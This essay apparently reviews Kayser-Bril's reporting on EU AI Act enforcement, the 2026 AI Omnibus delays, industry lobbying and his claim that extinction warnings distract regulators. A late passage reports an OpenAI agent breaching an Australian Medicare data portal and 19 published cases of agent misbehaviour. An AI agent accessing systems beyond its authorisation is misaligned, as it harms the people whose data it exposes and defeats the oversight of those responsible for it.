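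Many of the successes involved organisations that a local court or authority could easily reach, such as a town hall or a German credit bureau. A fine in Athens posed little threat to Clearview, but a Swedish court had already upheld a fine against the national police for using the company's software, as Kayser-Bril noted in his review of 2021. Authorities that cannot make a foreign supplier pay a fine can still stop its European customers from using its products. The AI Act gives them more scope to do this because it places duties on users as well as suppliers. Local organisations do not always comply, though. By Kayser-Bril's account, Polish banks ignored a law that required them to explain their credit decisions.

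These cases don't show how many organisations comply. Clearview ignored three maximum fines, and an authority left someone waiting for most of a year over the PimEyes complaint, but a journalist looking for failures will find them even where most organisations obey. Kayser-Bril concedes that it is impossible to know how many do. Better evidence would be the share of complaints that lead to a correction, and how long people wait for one.

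Kayser-Bril's argument is weaker when he uses the stock market as evidence. In December 2022, EU data protection authorities decided that Facebook and Instagram could not show personalised advertising without users' explicit consent. Meta's shares fell by 6% and recovered within a week, and he concluded that investors did not consider the GDPR much of a limit on Meta's business. They may equally have expected Meta to appeal or find another lawful way to sell advertising. The authorities took four years to decide on the original complaint, which is better evidence for his case.

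Although Kayser-Bril worried that nobody would enforce the AI Act, he saw reasons why it might fare better. France's team of experts on algorithms had grown to around 30 people in 2022, and Spain was about to open an agency to supervise AI. By 2026, however, EU lawmakers were citing the late arrival of national authorities as one reason to postpone the high-risk rules. In some countries, these authorities were not ready when the main duties were due to start.

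### The AI Omnibus

The AI Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as welfare scoring and CV sorting, by 16 months (the joint paper says 15), from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, a year longer than before. The duty to assess effects on fundamental rights was delayed along with the other rules for stand-alone systems. The article on registration kept its original date, but it depends on the postponed rules that define a high-risk system, so the database will probably have few entries until the end of 2027.

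The lack of technical standards was the best argument for the delay. A company that follows the EU's harmonised standards can presume it complies with the Act. Without them, it has to work out for itself what adequate risk management means, for example. The European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. The first standard came out only in October 2026, two months after the rules were originally due to apply, and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's research service.

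Civil society groups thought the Commission should have provided guidance and funded authorities properly instead of reopening the law. Both would have helped, but they would not have produced the standards by August 2026. The groups' criticism of how the Commission prepared the changes is more persuasive. ECNL, which campaigns for civic freedoms, reports in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that the Commission mainly invited businesses to its "reality check" meetings and did not properly assess the effects on fundamental rights.

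Businesses gained more time, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* told the firm's clients that the extension "does not materially reduce the work required". In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act overregulation and dismisses the changes as largely cosmetic. She and the campaigners want opposite things from the law, but neither side thinks the Omnibus simplified it.

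Some duties became lighter. Employers no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently; they only have to take measures that support their learning. Companies with up to 749 employees can file simpler technical documentation. AI in machinery moves to separate rules for machines, which campaigners fear will cover physical safety better than they cover the monitoring of workers.

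The Omnibus also lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. ECNL objects that this weakens data protection and that there are other ways to tackle discrimination. But an office can't check whether its risk score disadvantages Roma people without some way of telling who is Roma. Identifying people's ethnicity is also dangerous, as in Serbia, where a database uses it to assess their claims.

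The Commission had wanted to go further by ending the requirement that providers register systems they themselves judged not to be high-risk. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* describes the rejected proposal as one of the worst, because it would have let companies avoid key obligations with almost no public trace.

However, the entries will contain less information. The original list, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*, required a short summary of why the system was not high-risk and the names of the member states where it was available. The Omnibus deleted both requirements. A provider must still name the legal condition it relies on, so ECNL slightly overstates the change when it says the justification has disappeared. For example, a reader will learn that a provider claims its system performs a narrow procedural task, but not what the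 task is or why it should count as narrow.

The EU made the cut to reduce compliance costs, but the saving must be small. The provider still has to write the full justification and keep it ready for the authorities, and it presumably knows where it sells its product. Companies needed more time because the standards were late, but that delay does not justify giving the public less information.

The Omnibus strengthens enforcement by giving the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect companies, fine them and charge those that don't comply up to 5% of their average daily turnover for each day of delay. But the Omnibus also weakens national bodies that protect fundamental rights. They must now ask market surveillance authorities for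 documents that the Act would have let them request directly, though they keep any powers they have under other laws.

A separate proposal, still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect in July 2026, would narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data. Whether data counts as personal would depend on whether the company holding it can identify the people in it. ECNL warns that AI developers could then declare that their data is not personal and that they are therefore not profiling anyone. That would weaken the safeguard that stops companies from exempting systems that score people.

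## Industry influence and the argument about existential risk

Kayser-Bril first criticized the EU's AI policy in 2020, arguing that officials saw the technology much as the industry did. By 2026 he was making the stronger claim that AI companies had drawn politicians' attention away from documented harms by warning them about human extinction.

### The white paper of February 2020

Kayser-Bril wrote that the Commission's white paper "enthusiastically shares the vision of the industry" and that it quoted heavily from consultancies such as Capgemini and McKinsey. In his reading, the Commission treated the benefits of AI as real and any risk as "potential", and it valued regulation only as a way to make Europeans trust and adopt the technology. It had also dropped a ban on face recognition that it had considered in a draft.

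The point about consultancies is exaggerated. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) cites consultancies and market researchers four times, all on one page, for figures such as the share of manufacturers that use AI. Its chapter on risks draws on academic research and presents as fact the finding that some face analysis programs make far more errors with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

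Kayser-Bril was right about the tone, though. On the first page, the Commission wrote that AI "will" improve healthcare and farming but entails "potential risks". It argued that clear rules would build trust and thereby speed up the uptake of AI. But it also wanted regulation to minimise harm, and for high-risk uses it proposed mandatory record-keeping, human oversight and checks before a product goes on sale. Kayser-Bril described some of these plans himself, so his headline about forgotten regulation was harsher than his article. He correctly noticed that the Commission proposed no outright bans, which were added later in the AI Act.

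The dropped ban would have covered companies as well as public bodies. It would have lasted "three to five years" while experts worked out how to assess the technology, according to infolaw's *Divergence from EU*. Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition* reported that by 21 January 2020 the Commission had removed both the ban and a discussion of specific obligations for public administrations. Kayser-Bril did not mention that in the final paper the Commission promised a debate on which circumstances, "if any", might justify remote biometric identification, or that it said it would always treat such systems as high-risk.

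He did not say who had persuaded the Commission to drop the ban. Companies that sell face recognition stood to gain, but so did the police forces already using it. The white paper shows that the Commission shared the industry's optimism, but this is weaker evidence of influence than a record of who asked the Commission for what.

### From tobacco to extinction

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with a meeting of cigarette executives at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. Faced with research on the dangers of smoking, they decided to ask for more evidence instead of disputing the findings directly. Other industries copied them. In a March 2026 trial over addictive design, experts for Meta and YouTube still argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products.

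Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies are doing something new by stressing existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. Even the nuclear industry, which could plausibly cause a catastrophe, always played down the danger.

Kayser-Bril dates the strategy to the spring of 2023. That March, some executives, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. Politicians were then discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the pollution of public information, and the AI Act threatened the companies' profits. In his account, talk of a future catastrophe made those problems look small and made it seem that only the makers of AI could control it. He thinks Musk used the same trick in 2013, when he promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to block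 a high-speed railway in California.

On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". She was repeating a second open letter, from May. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril writes that she pushed to water down much of the AI Act a few months later.

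Kayser-Bril has no direct evidence of a plan. He raises the possibility of a secret meeting like the one at the Plaza, but thinks it more likely that executives saw how powerful the story was and "pushed ahead". His case therefore rests on timing and on who benefited. He also wrongly says that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the May letter. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published it, and the two companies' heads signed it alongside academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

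In his review of 2023, Kayser-Bril had called von der Leyen's sentence probably the year's most significant setback, but he explained it differently. He saw it as a sign that an ideology in which AI might become godlike had reached the top of politics. An executive can believe in the danger and also find it useful to talk about. But an executive who believes in it should be willing to accept costly rules, while one who only wants to distract regulators should resist them.

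### Warnings before 2023

Kayser-Bril claims that government documents from before 2023 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI, and gives the US government in 2016 as an example. In October of that year, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the White House's National Science and Technology Council, described a scenario in which superintelligent machines leave humans "extinct at worst". The council noted that some industry leaders had recently voiced this fear, but concluded that it should have little impact on current policy, and that the best preparation was to deal with existing problems, such as privacy and security, while funding research on the longer term.

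A 2016 draft of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, by the Luxembourg member Mady Delvaux, warned that AI might surpass human intellect within decades and threaten humanity's ability "to ensure the survival of the species". Kaja Kallas, then also a member, proposed deleting the passage, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Kaja KALLAS related to 2015/2103(INL)*. In 2021 the UK government's *National AI Strategy* promised to take seriously the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, but put existing systems first.

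His claim holds up better for the Commission. In the white paper, it listed discrimination, loss of privacy and unsafe products as risks, and did not mention extinction. The Commission's position did change in 2023, when its president used a major speech to repeat a warning that officials had previously ignored or set aside. Companies may have encouraged this, but they did not need to introduce the idea. ChatGPT had also come out in the meantime, which gave politicians their own reason to reconsider what AI might do.

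### What the lobbyists asked for

The companies certainly lobbied. In 2022 OpenAI repeatedly told European officials that its general-purpose systems, including GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, should not count as high-risk. *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) contrasted this with the company's public calls for stronger guardrails. The contrast supports Kayser-Bril's charge of duplicity, but the lobbying does not fit the strategy he describes, because in private OpenAI was playing down the risks of its products, much as he says the nuclear industry did.

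Other companies had also lobbied successfully before the first open letter. In February 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, reported in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* that American tech firms had already weakened safety obligations and won exemptions for some of their main products. It described years of direct pressure, covert groups, experts paid by the industry and a late intervention by the US government.

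The dispute then moved to general-purpose models, which negotiators called foundation models. In June 2023 Parliament voted to regulate them, and the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft travelled to Europe to meet commissioners and heads of state. Industry accounted for 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year up to November, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023). The group later put the full-year figure at 78%. Both figures show that companies had far better access than their critics, but not what they said in the meetings.

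According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), lobbying by two European start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, was decisive. Mistral put Cédric O, a former French digital minister, in charge of its EU relations. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reported that he pressed the French government to oppose rules on foundation models "in the name of innovation".

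In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy backed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters story in the Inquirer. Developers would publish information about their models, including the results of bias studies, and face sanctions only in limited circumstances. TechInformed quoted the governments as saying that the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems", not in the technology. This is nearly the opposite of an extinction argument, in which the technology itself is dangerous because a model could escape human control, whatever its customers planned to do with it.

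The three governments wanted to protect European companies that might compete with Silicon Valley. Jacobin (2024) pointed out that this argument looked weaker in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. But competitiveness has remained the industry's main theme. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* describes how Big Tech has presented the EU's choices in those terms, and reports that five American companies spent more than €35 million to influence EU tech rules in 2025.

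Most people who worried about extinction were on the other side of this dispute. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the March letter, had already campaigned for the Act to cover general-purpose AI. In the letter, it asked governments to impose a pause if companies would not agree to one. Parliament and the Spanish presidency of the Council wanted developers to test the most powerful models before release and let outsiders audit them afterwards.

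Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models, but Corporate Europe Observatory considers them so weak that such models are largely exempt. Its *Coded for Privileged Access* describes a later campaign by Big Tech against the code of practice that spells out those rules. Even so, the warnings of 2023 probably helped to add duties to the Act, if they affected it at all. The Article 6 exemption did weaken the Act, but its supporters argued for it on grounds of proportionality.

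Kayser-Bril does not mention the three governments. He blames von der Leyen but does not explain what she did in the months after her speech. Her Commission did later propose the AI Omnibus, but more than two years after the speech, and its supporters justified it by citing missing standards and the cost of compliance.

### A concern older than the companies

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research project AI Impacts, wrote *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* to answer people who think it was. She recalls staying in 2009 with some of the roughly twenty people in the southern San Francisco Bay Area who were worried about AI risk, before DeepMind (2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021) were founded. In 2016 her team surveyed AI experts, whose median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%.

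Many people who share the concern also have no AI product to sell. Bengio spent his career at a university and has called for strict regulation. An industry-wide strategy of raising alarm would have needed the support of the executives with the most to gain, but some of them have dismissed the danger. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving soon, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the New Yorker that he had never worried about the technology.

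Sam Altman's statements are harder to explain as a distraction. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, which suggests he believed it before he had a company to protect. By November 2023 he was saying he did not expect extinction, even though EU negotiators were fighting over foundation models that month and a distraction would have been most useful to him then.

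Kayser-Bril can accept most of this, because his claim is about how companies used the fear. A commenter on Grace's post drew the same distinction, agreeing that executives had not invented the risk but arguing that they might still talk it up. A product that could threaten humanity sounds powerful enough to be worth a large investment, the commenter reasoned, and a warning seems less self-serving than an advertisement. This is a plausible account of why the message appeals to executives, but it explains hype better than it explains a campaign against the AI Act.

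The claim that the debate about extinction crowded out other concerns is also hard to test. Politicians and journalists may well find a story about rogue machines easier to follow than one about statistical bias, as Kayser-Bril suggests. But he gives no example of a duty that lawmakers dropped, or an inquiry they abandoned, because they were busy with extinction. He would need something like that to show that people lost protection as a result.

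### AlgorithmWatch on long-term risk

AlgorithmWatch's position is milder than his. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus. They mainly criticise longtermism, the view that the far future should dominate decisions made today, and the methods some supporters use to defend it. Kayser-Bril did not sign the paper.

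The authors object above all to multiplying tiny reductions in extinction risk by the number of people who might live in the future. If a trillion people could live in the future, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would count as saving a million lives, more than almost any hospital or anti-discrimination law could save. But nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in a risk that has never materialised. The authors argue that the precise numbers in such calculations obscure how little is known, and that the calculations leave no room for rights, which other people's gains are not supposed to outweigh.

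This is a good objection to strong forms of longtermism, but it does not refute the worry about AI. More than eight billion people are alive now, so a 1% chance of extinction would mean over 80 million expected deaths, without counting anyone in the future. The 1% may be wrong, but a person can still give priority to preventing such a disaster for the same reason that they support flood defences.

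Loi and his co-authors also think the focus on extinction suits companies. They argue that the risk doesn't threaten the business, because profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. They note that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research, and worry about the influence that such money buys. Unlike Kayser-Bril, though, they describe a convenient fit between ideas and interests rather than a strategy.

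They propose instead to hold companies and governments to account now, partly because this would help later. They argue that human rights violations can erode democracy, and that a society with weak institutions would struggle to respond to any catastrophe. The White House officials of 2016 had reached a similar conclusion. On this view, inspectors who can demand documents about a hiring tool today would be better prepared to inspect a more dangerous system.

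### Forecasts about what AI could do

How suspicious the warnings look depends partly on how capable one thinks AI is. In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, Kayser-Bril wrote that AI might be "losing steam" and raised the possibility of a new "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest collapse. Two and a half years after GPT-3's release, he had found no documented use of it outside niche apps. Its biggest customer seemed to be Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers.

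A year later he acknowledged that hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT and its rivals, but he still described the chatbots' output as "entirely random" and attributed their breakthrough to marketing. He was right that they produced a great deal of misinformation, and his warnings about deepfakes of women and fake election clips have held up.

His judgement of the technology has not held up. The niche he mentioned became one of its main uses. By September 2026 Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, according to Infobae's report on a securities filing (October 2026). A machine that produced random text could not have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that September. Live Science (September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours.

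These mistakes do not affect his reporting on police or welfare offices, where simple software can do serious harm, but they matter more for his argument about existential risk. If AI were mainly a marketing success, executives who called it a threat to civilisation would almost have to be deluded or dishonest, but once the systems can do difficult work on their own, some of those executives may mean what they say.

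### The companies' proposals in 2026

Kayser-Bril published his argument in April 2026, before a run of incidents that made loss of control less speculative. Information Age (November 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not find out until September. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune (October 2026). None came close to threatening humanity, but the warnings no longer rest on "Terminator" and "The Matrix", as he had put it. The three-month silence over the Medicare breach is also the kind of failure that AlgorithmWatch wants companies to answer for.

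In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the pace at which they improve AI. Hendrix (2026) reported in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* that Altman and Musk endorsed the call. Congress was unlikely to legislate before the November elections, and President Trump said that AI risks did not concern him, so there was little new federal law for the executives to distract anyone from.

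In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei went further and proposed binding rules for the leading companies, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In 2023, by Kayser-Bril's account, no executive who called for a moratorium had observed one. Anthropic's delay, by contrast, was at least a small sacrifice, and Amodei asked for the kind of law that the diversion thesis says the warnings are meant to prevent.

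The sacrifice was very small, however. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project (December 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei still opposes a general pause, and a proposal places no burden on companies until lawmakers adopt it. When the EU drafted binding rules, OpenAI asked it to exempt OpenAI's products from the strictest ones. Supporting a specific bill throughout the legislative process, including the clauses that hurt them, would be better evidence of AI companies' sincerity than any essay.

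David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would bend regulation to serve themselves, according to Axios (December 2026). In September he had accused Anthropic of wanting to form a cartel and to replace product liability with an approval process. He also thought slowing down was simply good business, because customers want reliable products and a damaging cyberattack could expose a company to huge claims.

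Sacks and Kayser-Bril both suspect that companies warn about existential risk out of self-interest, but Kayser-Bril thinks the warnings help them avoid regulation, while Sacks thinks they help them obtain regulation that smaller rivals cannot afford. A company could try to avoid regulation in Brussels and obtain it in Washington. But if blocking a law and requesting one both count as proof of the same strategy, almost nothing an executive does could count as evidence against it.
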